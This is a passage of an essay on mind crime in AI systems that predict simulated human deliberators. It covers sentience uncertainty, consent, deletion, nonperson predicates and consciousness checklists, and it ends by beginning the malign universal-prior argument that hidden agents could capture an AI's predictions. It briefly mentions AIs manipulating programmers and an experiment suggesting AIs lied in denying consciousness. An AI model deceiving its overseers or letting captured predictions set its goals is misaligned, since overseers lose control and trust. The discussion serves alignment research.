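The AI's designers may have to decide what it is allowed to run before anyone knows which theory is true. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that people should take precautions in proportion to the risk once the evidence makes it a realistic possibility that a system is sentient, without waiting for certainty. Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that a being deserves some moral consideration if it has a non-negligible chance of being sentient, and suggest one in a thousand as the threshold. With several co-authors, they applied similar reasoning to AI companies in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), which recommends that companies acknowledge the issue, assess their systems and prepare policies. Bradley and Saad also hold that a system deserves moral consideration if the evidence gives it a non-negligible probability of being a moral patient.

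These positions leave open how much consideration an uncertain case should get. BioEdge reports that Sandberg would have people assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. Someone could instead weight an emulation's interests by the probability that it has any. If that probability were 1 per cent, a simulated woman's pain would count a hundred times as much under Sandberg's rule as under the second approach.

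Sandberg's rule is also easier to apply to an emulation than to a coarser model, because someone deciding how to treat an emulated person can ask how they would treat the original. A calculation that covers a thousand possible people at once has no original, and nobody knows which of its steps, if any, might involve pain.

### Confinement and suffering

The comparison between a deliberator and a resentful prisoner came from a reader of Christiano's proposal in 2012. The reader imagined keeping Christiano in a box for the rest of his life to answer a single moral question. Christiano might become mentally ill after the first ten years, and an exact simulation of him would fare just as badly. Engineers cannot simply cut resentment and boredom out of a brain to prevent this. Ending the simulation as soon as he answered would shorten his confinement, but he might then think of little except his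 approaching death.

Christiano replies that the deliberator H could make pleasant surroundings and find company. This is a good answer for the deliberation as defined, but only the parts that the AI actually runs could hurt anyone. The AI has no unlimited computer to give H, so if H tried to use one, the AI would have to guess what it would do or stop the run.

The AI might also run the most distressing part of the deliberation most often. H wakes up alone, separated from everyone they know and responsible for the future of the world. If the first two days are distressing and the next hundred years are happy, distress takes up about 0.005 per cent of the whole deliberation. But an AI might run only the first week, in which case distress takes up 29 per cent of the simulated time. If it runs that week a million times, the simulated people spend two million days in distress.

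The AI could dull the simulated deliberators' distress. Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems. Doing this to a human deliberator could change the answer she reaches, because someone who has never felt pain may judge other people's pain differently. Bradley and Saad expect that disabling an emulation's pain centre would also impair her functioning. They also warn that an unusual mind could undergo "alien harms", which humans cannot experience or even imagine. Christiano's deliberators might alter themselves a great deal over the centuries, so painkillers designed for human brains might eventually stop working on them.

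Confinement may wrong people even when they are comfortable. Bradley and Saad compare Emma, who cannot leave the company's virtual environments, with an innocent prisoner. H is freer than Emma in some ways, since nobody watches for forbidden thoughts or tries to train H to obey. Christiano's scheme doesn't require anyone to deceive H either, because having an unlimited computer is a strong clue that H is not in the ordinary world. But if the AI plans to stop the simulation after a week, H may spend that week preparing for a century in it.

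H also depends completely on whoever controls the hardware. Chomanski compares this kind of vulnerability to that of a small child, except that it might last for the emulation's whole life. To test whether creating such a person is wrong, he imagines a genie making an offer to a man called Balthasar. The genie will turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance of a decent life, but will also implant a device that lets Balthasar change the child's personality, or kill the child, by pressing a button. Chomanski thinks whether Balthasar may accept depends on how people with such power are likely to use it. He may accept in a world where everyone reliably does what is right, but not in a world of cruel and selfish people.

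Holden Karnofsky argues in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* that whoever controls the environment of digital people, his term for conscious people who live in computers, could free them from disease and violence or subject them to terrible abuse. In simulated deliberation, an AI that is still learning what its values require would have this control. People would have to trust it to treat the deliberators well before the deliberators had told it what good treatment was.

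### Consent

The designers could choose a volunteer who knows what being the deliberator involves. The emulation would start with the volunteer's memories and values, so it would probably say that it had volunteered too. If what matters about identity is a shared past and character, the volunteer's agreement might be enough.

The volunteer goes home after the scan, and only the emulation has to live through the deliberation. The volunteer is therefore less like a patient agreeing to an operation than like someone agreeing to an operation on an identical twin. Chomanski argues that adults may choose to accept great vulnerability, as when they board an aeroplane, but that creating an emulation imposes vulnerability on someone who could not accept or refuse it beforehand.

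The AI could ask the emulation for consent as soon as it was running. Bradley and Saad raise several problems with relying on Emma's consent, and some apply here too. She cannot consent to the process that creates her until it is over. Her consent also has to be informed, and she has to keep giving it as she changes. Deliberators should change a great deal, because the purpose is to find out what they would think after revising their opinions. Someone who agreed to a hundred years of reflection might reasonably want to stop after ten.

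If an emulation can refuse to take part, it must also have a way to keep existing afterward. An AI that deletes everyone who refuses gives them little choice, and one that keeps running them has to find computing power for people who are no longer helping.

The designers might look for someone who would love the work. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, an example by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza in which a conscious spacecraft is designed to passionately want to dive into the sun and send back data. It knows its makers gave it this desire and is delighted. Some people still think its makers wrong it, particularly if the mission is trivial or if it never gets a chance to reconsider its values. These objections are weaker for a deliberator, whose mission is extremely important and who has unlimited time to reconsider. They become strong again when the AI runs one deliberator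 for only a week to reduce its uncertainty slightly.

Most of the people in the simulation may not correspond to anyone who volunteered. If 1,000 candidate models fit a volunteer's brain data, at least 999 of them differ from the woman who signed the consent form, and some might not have signed it. A simulated deliberator might also emulate friends for company without asking the originals.

### Deletion, pausing and storage

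Christiano's definition does not require deleting the deliberators, but an AI that predicts them by running many models would have a practical reason to delete those models afterwards to free memory. Sandberg told Live Science that death is usually bad for several connected reasons. It may involve suffering, and it permanently ends a person's experience and identity. For an emulation, these harms can occur separately. If someone deletes it and restores it from a backup, it loses only what happened after the backup. Sandberg calls such losses partial deaths and thinks they may not be as bad.

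In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya, a conscious AI who backs herself up once a year and dies while parachuting. A week later, her friends meet a restored Shriya who remembers nothing of the last five months and will have to retake her knitting course. If the backup were ten years old, the loss would be much greater. If it dated from when she was five, the restored Shriya would probably grow into a different person, and the accident would be much more like an ordinary death. Schwitzgebel concludes that death would be a matter of degree for people like her.

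One rough way to compare deletions in a simulated deliberation is by how much experience each one destroys that no other copy shares. If the AI deletes a branch after one day, only that day is lost, provided that another copy from the same starting point carries on. A branch that has reflected for a hundred years has had more experience than nearly any human being, and may have new convictions and friendships that no other copy shares. Neither restarting the original scan nor keeping the branch's answer would bring that person back.

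Pausing a run is easier to justify than deleting it, because the paused person feels nothing and can pick up the same thought later. But a pause that never ends has the same effect as a deletion. Gizmodo reports a worry that emulations might need a right to run at the same speed as the rest of society to take part in it, but a deliberator has no outside society to keep up with.

Arbital's suggestion that an AI should store the people it simulates instead of discarding them only helps if someone eventually runs them again. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman similarly recommend that developers of advanced AI systems keep enough information to reconstruct the systems, so that later generations could revive them and give them better lives. Bradley and Saad ask when an emulation's makers should take such backups and how anyone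 could guarantee that nobody ever destroys them. A million branches of one simulated person would need a million separate records, because each branch ends as a somewhat different person.

Karnofsky describes temporary copies that finish a task and then retire to a pleasant virtual life, run very slowly to save money. The hardware for one working deliberator could support a thousand retired ones running at a thousandth of normal speed. The AI could promise this retirement to each deliberator at the start, which would also make their consent more meaningful.

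Some emulations might not mind deletion. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes groups of copies that willingly sacrifice themselves for goals they share. A worker could save a copy of herself when rested and alert. For each short task, a fresh copy started from that save would do the work and then agree to deletion. This would be attractive for a deliberation because it also limits value drift, since every copy starts with the same values and is deleted before they can change much.

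There are respectable reasons for accepting such an arrangement. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories and intentions, rather than remaining the same individual. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds a functionally identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer that the traveller dies. He notes that the survey did not ask about deleting one copy while another lives on. To someone with Parfit's outlook, such a deletion might be no worse than waking up with no memory of the night before. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death for her country, especially if other copies could take up their projects.

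But choosing deliberators for this attitude would affect what they conclude. People who regard individuals as replaceable might design a future in which everyone is replaceable, and the AI would then pursue that future as humanity's considered judgement. Their attitude might also change after they had spent fifty years developing into distinct individuals.

### People inside the deliberation

The deliberators could create many more people than the AI's designers did. Christiano suggested that H might recover companions by simulating whole worlds like Earth. A reader replied that no moral person would do this, because rerunning Earth's history means rerunning its wars, famines and plagues. More than 100 billion people have lived on Earth, so one complete rerun would contain at least 100,000 times as many people as a million runs with one deliberator each.

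No real computer is likely to run the whole simulated history, and people who appear only in its mathematical definition do not suffer. But the AI might cause suffering by running parts of the history to find out what the deliberators would learn from it. It could run only the scenes that influence them most, and these might well be the most terrible ones.

The deliberators' views about simulated people therefore matter. Once H sees the unlimited computer, H will realise that their situation is hypothetical. H might then decide that nobody in a hypothetical situation counts morally, and feel free to rerun as many histories as seem useful. If the AI then ran those parts of the deliberation to predict their outcome, its simulations would contain the people H had dismissed. A deliberator who thought these people might be real would be more careful about rerunning histories, so the AI would have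 fewer atrocities to simulate.

### How large the harm could be

Suppose an AI runs a million simulations of deliberators, and each covers 100 subjective years. This makes 100 million person-years of apparent experience. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the deliberators are moral patients, the expected amount is

1,000,000 runs × 100 years × 0.01 = 1,000,000 person-years,

the equivalent of about 12,500 human lives of 80 years each. If the AI deletes everyone afterwards and each deletion is a death, it also causes 10,000 expected deaths.

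A million expected person-years could be good or bad, depending on how the deliberators live. Let *b* be the share of years that go badly and *k* the number of good years needed to balance one bad year. The net value, in good years, is 1,000,000 × (1 − *b* − *kb*).

| Share of years that go badly | Expected bad years | Net value if one bad year cancels one good year | Net value if one bad year cancels ten good years |
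|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | +980,000 | +890,000 |
| 10% | 100,000 | +800,000 | −100,000 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 0 | −4,500,000 |

The result turns negative when *b* is larger than 1 / (1 + *k*). If one bad year cancels ten good ones, the result is negative when more than about 9 per cent of the years are bad. Nobody has good evidence about what *b* would be. Caviola and Saad's participants disagreed about whether digital minds would have good or bad lives overall, though they leaned slightly towards good. They were also asked about machine learning systems, and simulated deliberators could have very different lives.

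Many people would reject the last two columns. Bradley and Saad argue that pleasures do not generally cancel wrongs. They quote Schwitzgebel's example that supporting a large pay rise for a colleague does not give someone the right to punch her in the nose. Compensation is even less plausible when it goes to someone else, as a generous gift to a stranger does nothing for the victim of a theft. On this view, a million happy deliberators do not make up for one who suffers, and the relevant figure is the expected number of bad years.

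The risk is also concentrated in one unlikely outcome, which the expected figure does not show. The deliberators all run on the same kind of hardware and have the same kind of mind, so if one of them is a moral patient, the rest probably are too. This leaves about a 99 per cent chance that the AI harms nobody and a 1 per cent chance that moral patients live all 100 million person-years. Someone who especially wants to avoid enormous disasters will think this worse than a guaranteed one million person-years, even though the average is the same.

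In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2017) asks whether living the same life many times has many times the value of living it once, or only the same value. Suppose 1,000 candidate models each go through 1,000 branches of 100 years, and each candidate's branches are identical until the last year. The runs contain 100 million years, but only 1,099,000 distinct ones. If identical experiences count only once, the expected figure falls from a million to about 11,000.

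The other question is how a computer's speed affects the amount of harm. A fast computer might run a subjective century in an hour. Some of Caviola and Saad's participants raised the possibility that well-being depends on how long an experience really lasts rather than how long it seems to last. This view would be hard to defend to a deliberator who remembered a hundred years of misery. If it is right, a million runs would amount to a million hours, or about 114 years, and the expected figure would be a little over one year.

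### The argument from larger stakes

Some people might accept a million person-years of harm if it helped to give a powerful AI good values. One possible approach Arbital lists is to ignore the problem until civilisation expands beyond the solar system. The harm would be small compared with everything that depends on getting AI right, so avoiding it might not be worth significantly reducing the chance of success.

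If a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, the future would contain 10^18 person-years. Raising the probability of that future by one in a trillion would add a million expected person-years, as many as the million runs contain. Some estimates of the future's size are much higher, often because they include huge populations of digital people. But someone who gives simulated deliberators a 1 per cent chance of mattering should discount future digital people by the same factor.

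Bradley and Saad are suspicious of this kind of reasoning. People have often committed atrocities against outsiders, supposedly to benefit their own group, and society elsewhere sets a very high bar for harming some people to help others. They also discuss a company that mistreats emulations because a less scrupulous rival might otherwise get ahead. If every company reasons this way, together they create the race they use to justify the mistreatment.

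The one-in-a-trillion figure is another reason for suspicion. Hardly anyone can estimate a decision's effect on the long-term future that precisely, so a person who accepted the arithmetic could use it to justify almost any cruelty that might conceivably help. The harm also might not stay small. Arbital warns against tolerating mind crime even for the time an AI needs to work out how to avoid it, because a fast AI might do enormous harm in that time.

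Arbital adds that ignoring the problem might backfire if the people making the decision are themselves in a simulation. If many civilisations face this decision and conclude that the stakes justify running and deleting simulated people, then anyone weighing the same decision has more reason to suspect that they are one of those simulated people.

Someone who argues that a good future outweighs the harm to simulated deliberators must still show that simulating them in detail makes that future more likely. An AI that doesn't run a million deliberators could usually still work toward a good future by using rougher predictions, asking living people, or postponing decisions that depend on fine details of what the deliberators would think. The larger stakes justify the detailed simulations only to the extent that these alternatives are more likely to fail.

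## Telling an AI which computations are not people

An AI could predict a deliberation without harming anyone inside the prediction if it ran only programs that it knew were not people. Yudkowsky proposed in 2008 that designers give the AI a test called a nonperson predicate. Before the AI runs a program, the test returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". It may return "don't know" for any number of programs that are not people, but it must never return "definitely not a person" for a program that is one.

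The word "person" is a little misleading here. Phil Goetz complained in a comment on Arbital's mind crime entry that it switches between "sapient" and "sentient", although "sentient" covers at least all mammals and "sapient" just means intelligent. The distinction matters because a crude model of a deliberator might be no more intelligent than a dog and still be able to suffer, so a test meant to prevent suffering should not clear it.

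A one-sided test is easier to build than a full theory of consciousness, which would have to sort every program correctly. The test needs only one property that every person must have, because any program without it is not a person. For example, if nothing can be conscious without keeping some record of its recent states, the test could clear every program that keeps no such record, even if nobody knew which of the others were conscious. Yudkowsky thought half an understanding of consciousness would be enough in theory, though he suspected that in practice nobody can "halfway stop being confused".

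Some of his readers doubted that such a test could exist. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, and one reader suspected that consciousness is undecidable in the same way. But Turing's result still allows a checker to get many cases right. It can report that a program with no loops that prints one word will stop, and answer "don't know" about the hard cases. A nonperson predicate only has to do the same, identifying some computations that are not people and answering "don't know" about the rest.

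It is also easy to build a useless test that never makes a mistake. It could answer "don't know" every time or, in an example from Arbital's *Nonperson predicate*, clear only rocks. To help predict a deliberation, the test has to clear some programs that model humans acceptably well. Yudkowsky had no such test. His readers suggested clearing anything that cannot learn, or any calculation that does not repeatedly feed its results back into itself, such as one or two matrix multiplications. Another reader would have barred simulations powerful enough to carry out any computation, but thought this would probably leave an AI too poor at modelling other minds. None of these tests would clear a good model of a deliberator, because it has to learn from arguments and build each thought on the ones before.

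One reader proposed that if the test returns "don't know" for a model, the AI should be banned only from running it. Yudkowsky agreed that this was an important distinction. The AI could still reason about the model in the abstract, provided that the reasoning also passed the test.

### Programs that slip through

Arbital points out that the designers cannot save work by declaring a whole class of programs not to be people if that class is Turing-complete, meaning that its members can carry out any computation if they are large enough and start from the right data. Simulations of gravity are one such class, because an enormous system of stars and planets could in principle act as a computer, and that computer could run a person.

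The Game of Life is a more practical example. It is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, and enthusiasts have built working computers inside it. If a computer can emulate a person, a big enough grid can too. The designers could still tell the AI that a simulation of the Sun and eight planets is not a person, and neither is a grid of a hundred cells, which is too small to describe one. But they would have to set limits on size, and nobody knows how small a mind can be. A limit low enough to be safe might also exclude the computation needed for a good weather forecast.

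A weather forecast would contain a person only by a strange accident, but an AI looking for accurate models of people could be led to one by the search itself. When designers forbid the option that a powerful optimiser ranks highest, it moves to the best option they did not forbid, which often has the same fault. Arbital calls this the nearest unblocked strategy problem.

Suppose an AI can choose from a million programs, of which 1,000 are people. The test clears all 999,000 of the others, but it also clears ten of the people by mistake. Only about one in 100,000 of the programs that passed is a person, but the AI selects for the most accurate model of a deliberator, and the ten people may well be more accurate than anything else that passed. The AI might then run those ten and hardly any of the rest.

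Yudkowsky made the same argument in the discussion below the entry. If a definition of sapience covers all but a few sapient programs, the best model of a human mind that falls outside the definition is unusually likely to be one of those few. It might be an ordinary simulated person whose code is scrambled enough to escape notice. A list of permitted programs has the same weakness as a list of forbidden ones, because the AI might find a permitted "gravitational model" that encodes a human. The AI could end up running such a program without deceiving anyone, just by choosing the most accurate program that is allowed.

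### Checking the checker

The test is a program, so it could contain a person too. Bogdan Butnaru, another commenter on Arbital, gave an obvious example: a test that runs a program and asks it whether it feels conscious. If the program is a person, the harm has happened before the test can return "don't know".

Subtler tests may have the same problem. Suppose a test classifies a program by predicting whether a thoughtful human would consider it conscious. Predicting this well might involve modeling the human in such detail that the model is itself a person. The test could then create a person even when the program being tested contains none.

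Suppose an AI runs a computation S(*p*) to test whether a program *p* contains a person. Before running S(*p*), the AI needs to know that S(*p*) itself contains no person. It could test S(*p*) by running S(S(*p*)), but it would first have to test S(S(*p*)), and so on without end.

People can stop this regress if they establish, once and by their own reasoning, that the test never contains a person, whatever program it examines. A test that only counts how much memory a program uses would qualify. The regress therefore doesn't rule out a nonperson predicate, but the test has to be simple enough for people to confirm that it contains no person, and simple tests tend to identify only simple programs as nonpersons.

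Examining a program in pieces might help. *Faithful simulation* (Yudkowsky, 2016) considers how an AI could check that a planned emulation would behave like the original brain. Running millions of candidate brains for ten seconds each might create millions of people and then kill them. Yudkowsky would prefer the AI to check neurons and synapses in groups no larger than about two cortical columns (small blocks of brain tissue) and infer from those checks that the whole brain would work. Small errors in the same direction could still add up. For example, if every simulated synapse released slightly too much serotonin, each might look fine on its own, but the emulated person could become a psychopath.

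Below that article, Christiano suggested a different standard, under which a model would be good enough if an equally capable system found it hard to distinguish from the original by its inputs and outputs. This test would catch the serotonin problem if the change in behaviour was noticeable, but somebody has to run the model to see its outputs.

Checking an emulation piece by piece works better for accuracy than for personhood. If every part closely matches the original, that is some evidence that the whole does. But neither a single neuron nor a pair of cortical columns is a person, so a test that cleared a program if none of its parts was a person would clear an emulation of an entire human brain.

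### Asking the AI for the answer

People who do not know which programs are conscious might leave the question to an AI that is better at philosophy. In 2008, a reader asked Yudkowsky why the question was a problem for the designers, when the point of building a friendly AI was to have it answer hard moral questions. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would have to understand consciousness "without ever simulating anything conscious".

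Arbital calls this a development-order issue, because the designers would need to know which computations are people before they could safely ask an AI what they would conclude about personhood after a thousand years of thought. To predict their conclusion, the AI has a reason to model people examining their own experience, and those models are probably among the most likely to be conscious. Even asking it to think about consciousness in the abstract might be risky.

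Having to tell an AI which computations are not people is especially awkward for indirect normativity, which appeals largely because it lets people put off philosophical questions until the deliberators can answer them. Most questions can wait. For example, leaving open whether values attach to experiences or to whole histories harms nobody inside the AI. But the AI needs at least a partial answer about personhood before it starts predicting the deliberators in detail. Yudkowsky noted that the designers could separately specify whose volition the AI should extrapolate, perhaps by pointing at particular people, and leave it to discover what else counts as sentient. That would avoid arguments about whom to include, but the AI might still create sentient beings while finding out.

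Humans are better placed than the AI to begin this work. Another of Yudkowsky's readers observed that people cannot make the mistake, because their minds are too limited to simulate somebody in full. A philosopher can therefore study consciousness for a lifetime without creating anyone, though a lifetime may not be enough to solve the problem. A different reader was less sure about novelists, who are often advised to be cruel to their characters.

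### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Christiano thought the AI would need much less than a finished theory, since even with a primitive understanding of someone's views, it would know not to simulate that person literally. He called this the "obvious patch", and he could not think of a realistic way to make an AI accept correction that wouldn't also solve the problem.

Yudkowsky replied that an AI with unlimited understanding of humans would easily detect mind crime, but he did not see how it could gain that understanding without first committing a great deal of mind crime.

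Christiano found this confusing. He asked Yudkowsky to consider the first AI that could predict reasonably well how Yudkowsky would answer the question "Might X constitute mindcrime?", where X is a description of some computation. The AI could make some mistakes, as long as it flagged all mindcrime as a possible problem and recognised that most useful computation was fine. Christiano asked whether building this AI would already involve serious moral harm. If not, he did not see why the problem was circular.

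Yudkowsky answered that it would. He thought the task needed nearly the same abilities as building a friendly AI, and that training a system to do it by brute force might easily involve simulating trillions of models of him. He added that he and Christiano had very different intuitions about how well ordinary training on examples could answer deep philosophical questions.

Christiano's system is a nonperson predicate, except that it learns from human judgement instead of applying a theory. This gives it an advantage against loopholes. A fixed test examines only the program, but Christiano's AI would also consider the reason for running it, and the aim of predicting what somebody will do is a warning sign. He imagined the AI choosing its thoughts as it chose its actions, according to its best idea of what it ought to do, rather than one part proposing models while another tried to catch the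 bad ones. Its skill at finding models and its skill at judging them could therefore grow together.

That is a good answer to the example with ten undetected people. The undetected people are dangerous because the AI searches for accuracy and treats the test as its only restriction. An AI that also cared about the reason for the restriction would be suspicious of a gravity simulation that was good at moral philosophy for no clear reason.

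An AI may be unable to tell whether a model it is considering is a person. Christiano suggests that it ask about such cases or avoid them, as long as this is a small burden compared with the rest of the project. The size of the burden depends on how many cases there are. If an AI considers a trillion models and is unsure about one in a million, it has a million questions. A person who answered one a minute, day and night, would need nearly two years. The AI could ask about kinds of models instead, but then it would have to decide which models were of the same kind. It could also avoid every doubtful model, but these might be the ones it needed to predict the deliberators' finer judgements.

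Yudkowsky showed only that the problem could be circular. He conjectured that learning to judge which computations are people would involve simulating people, and later experience gives this little support. Language models can discuss whether a described computation might be conscious, and they learned to do so from text, without scans of a philosopher's brain. Nobody has shown that these models are not moral patients themselves, but they are much less capable than the AI Yudkowsky thought a sensible conversation about the subject would require.

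But a sensible conversation may not be enough. In a related thread on Arbital, a participant distinguished predictions of humans that are "really actually accurate" from those that are only reasonable given earlier observations, and thought the first kind might require some mind crime. An AI that has read philosophers' writing on consciousness can reproduce their opinions about familiar cases. It has no such guide for a calculation that covers a thousand possible people at once, because philosophers have hardly discussed such calculations and would disagree if they did.

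Yudkowsky asked Christiano which abilities the AI would develop, and in what order, so that it harmed no one along the way. Christiano asked Yudkowsky what kind of computation would be both very hard to classify and impossible to avoid. Christiano's question seems easier to answer for simulated deliberation than for most of an AI's work. A partial model of a person changing her mind about ethics is hard to classify, and an AI that has to predict the change precisely may need one. Christiano's patch is therefore much more convincing for an AI that can work with rough predictions than for one that keeps trying to learn more about U.

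### Other proposals

The most cautious proposal on Arbital's list is a limited AI that models no minds, possibly not even its own, except with a narrow class of models that its designers are confident are not sentient. The entry calls this behaviourism. Such an AI would also have trouble manipulating its programmers, which is another reason to want one. The test would be much easier to build, because it would only have to clear enough programs for one valuable task, such as an engineering project. But an AI that cannot model minds cannot predict a deliberation in any detail. Its designers would have to use it for something else or find a procedure that does not need a simulated deliberation.

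Another proposal is to let the AI run some programs that are people, but have it store them instead of erasing them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that the AI would still have to know which programs to store. A one-sided test would be enough, because the AI could store every program that the test failed to clear. If the test returned "don't know" for a program that was not a person, the AI would waste some storage but could still use the model.

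The records might take surprisingly little space. If a program is deterministic, the AI can recreate any run exactly from the program and its inputs, as another commenter noted. If a million runs used the same program and differed only in an eight-byte number that sets their random choices, the AI could record all the differences in eight megabytes. But it could then bring someone back only by rerunning her life from the beginning, including anything terrible that happened in it. Saving her final state would avoid this but take far more space. Neither kind of record prevents suffering during the original run.

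Arbital combines storage with trying to keep the modelled people happy. The AI would help humans understand consciousness while committing only a little mind crime, and its designers would ask it to avoid repeated random simulations where possible. They might also put a happy person at the centre of an approval-directed agent, an AI that does what its overseer would approve of. This could work quite well for one complete emulation, because people know roughly what makes a human miserable and can ask the emulated person how she is. It is harder with the partial models that the AI discards on the way. To keep them content, the AI would have to find out which of them can feel anything and what they feel, which is more than a nonperson predicate has to establish.

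Another option is to try to solve the philosophical problem first. Arbital suggests doing this within a couple of decades, in enough detail to state the answer crisply to an AI. Progress is not encouraging. Schwitzgebel's book *AI and Consciousness* opens by claiming that experts do not know, and society will not know, whether advanced AI systems are conscious. It lists ten features that might be essential to consciousness and argues against attempts to prove any of them essential by introspection or by analysing concepts. A nonperson predicate needs an essential feature, because designers could then safely classify any program that lacked it as a nonperson.

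### Consciousness indicators as a screening test

The closest thing to a practical test at present is a checklist of 14 indicators, which Butlin, Long and colleagues derived from neuroscientific theories of consciousness in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). For example, global workspace theory links consciousness to a limited store of information that is available to many specialised processes at once, and higher-order theories link it to representing one's own mental states. An assessor examines how an AI system works to see which indicators it has. Butlin and colleagues concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with the indicators.

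Looking for indicators of consciousness avoids having to trust a system's own answer about whether it is conscious. Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* describes an experiment that applied a kind of lie detector to the inner workings of AIs. The results suggested that the AIs were sincere when they claimed to be conscious and lying when they denied it, but the AIs might only have been copying what humans write. A model of a deliberator is supposed to copy a human, so its answer would be even weaker evidence. An assessor can also look for the indicators in a program's design without running it.

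Designers could turn the checklist into a nonperson predicate by clearing a program only if it had none of the indicators. The theories often disagree, and *AI and Consciousness: Shifting Focus Towards Tractable Questions* (2026) notes that one system could be conscious according to some and unconscious according to others. A one-sided test can deal with this by clearing only programs that are unconscious according to every theory on the list. If no ordinary computer program can be conscious, as some theories hold, the test will withhold clearance from many programs unnecessarily, but it will never clear a person.

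The list could still be incomplete. Its theories come from research on human brains, and a program might be conscious in a way that no human is. *Can we assess consciousness in AI?* argues that computational indicators can never have as much evidence behind them as the brain processes researchers derive them from. The paper uses this to question whether anyone could judge a particular AI to be conscious. The same problem applies to judging that a program is not conscious, because a program that lacks an indicator could still be conscious unless consciousness requires that indicator.

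The checklist was not meant to give such verdicts either. The latest version, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), says that indicators can "inform credences", meaning they can raise or lower the probability that a system is conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* reports that this version also argues that the method can accommodate theories besides computational functionalism, the view that running the right computations is enough for consciousness. The same paper mentions work by Campero (2024) on indicators of experiences that feel good or bad, which would be more relevant to suffering. With more indicators, the test would be safer but would clear fewer programs.

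The models most useful to an AI for predicting a deliberation would probably fail the checklist, though it would clear simple programs, such as spreadsheets, that hardly anyone worried about. A deliberator brings many kinds of information to bear on one question and thinks about her own beliefs and feelings. A good model of her reasoning may need parts that serve the same functions, and it would then have indicators from at least two theories.

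Designers could accept a small risk instead of demanding certainty. A commenter in *Seq Rerun: Nonperson Predicates*, a later LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's post, compared the problem to filtering spam. A spam filter learns from messages that people have already sorted, then estimates the probability that each new message is spam. Nobody has a collection of programs correctly sorted into people and nonpeople, at least for the difficult cases, so a similar filter for programs would have nothing reliable to learn from. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) takes a different approach to graded evidence. It groups indicators into five dimensions that matter for welfare and links stronger evidence to stronger duties of protection.

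Graded evidence works better for a company assessing a few AI systems than for an AI sorting through its own hypotheses. If the AI ran every model with less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a person, and a trillion models fell just below that limit, the expected number of people among them would be about a billion. To bring that number below one, the AI would have to be almost certain that each model was not a person, and the indicators cannot support that much confidence.

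They might be more useful as advice to an AI of the kind Christiano imagined. If two models of a deliberator predicted equally well, and only one had a global workspace and represented its own mental states, the AI would have a good reason to run the other one.

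## How malign hypotheses could capture the prediction

An AI could avoid mind crime and still get the deliberators' conclusion wrong, because someone inside one of the hypotheses the AI uses to make its prediction may have chosen the answer.

The sealed room in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* is a simpler case than Christiano's construction. Suppose a woman spends a year in the room deciding what goals to give a powerful AI. Her colleagues give a long sensor recording to a predictor based on the universal prior, ask it what she will type at the end, and plan to act on the prediction at once. Anyone who can change the prediction can choose the AI's goals without going near the room.

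### Where the argument came from

Before he published his construction, Christiano (2011) raised a similar worry in *Hazards for formal specifications*, which considers what could go wrong when someone tries to specify a human mathematically using a measure of simplicity based on program length. According to a machine-written abstract of the post, one problem can arise without hostile agents. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of a person's behaviour may be a description of the whole universe rather than of the person alone. Someone with far greater resources might also simulate the person along with the experiment, and alter the simulated surroundings to control the result. Finally, agents might change their behaviour if they realise that others are trying to learn about it.

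The post appeared in December 2011, four months before Christiano published the definition of U. His 2016 post *What does the universal prior actually look like?* extended the worry from specifying people to predicting anything. His example was a camera that an AI uses in 2020 to make economically important decisions. He argued that if people used the universal prior for a decision that mattered, hypotheses controlled by agents would probably make up the largest part of the prior.

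The fullest step-by-step version of the argument is Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, from October 2020. Xu, an alignment researcher, claimed little originality beyond filling in the steps and inventing examples. People have argued about it ever since. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* page lists ten posts published between June 2018 and April 2025. One of them, *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, says that Christiano's reasoning never made sense to its author.

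### Short programs that contain universes

Xu starts with python^10, an invented programming language that works like Python except that programmers must type every letter outside quotation marks ten times in a row. Python has a command, exec, that runs the quoted text after it as code. The shortest way to write almost any program in python^10 is therefore to type exec with its letters repeated and put an ordinary Python program inside the quotation marks. If the designers had built python^10 to be more secure than Python, they would have wasted their effort, because nearly all its short programs would really be Python programs.

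The shortest program that predicts the woman's answer might be similarly indirect. A program could describe her and the room and work out what she will type. It could also describe the whole Earth, or start at the beginning of the universe, run the laws of physics forward, and read off what she types billions of years later. Starting with the universe may take fewer bits than starting with the room, because the universe may have begun in a simpler state than a room with a person in it.

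The universal prior doesn't penalize this apparent waste, because it doesn't depend on how long a program runs. A program that repeats a step 10^100 times can even be shorter than one that repeats it 83,641,907 times, because "10^100" takes fewer characters to write. The difficult part is giving the program instructions for finding a particular sensor in the simulated universe and turning its physical state into bits.

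Another program could simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate this one, and output what they predict the woman will type. If their universe is simpler than ours, this could be the shortest program that makes the prediction. It would be the equivalent of using exec, and her colleagues would be relying on predictions made by beings they don't know.

A short program may be enough to produce a universe with inhabitants. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, has very short rules. A Turing machine is a very simple model of a computer that switches between settings, called states, as it works. Christiano suggested in 2016 that even Turing machines with two to four states could probably produce universes hospitable to life. Xu argues that evolution is a simple process and could probably happen in many such universes. Evolved creatures would tend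 to spread, because more resources would usually help them get whatever they want. If the program runs for long enough, they might control most of their universe.

### How the agents could reach a predictor

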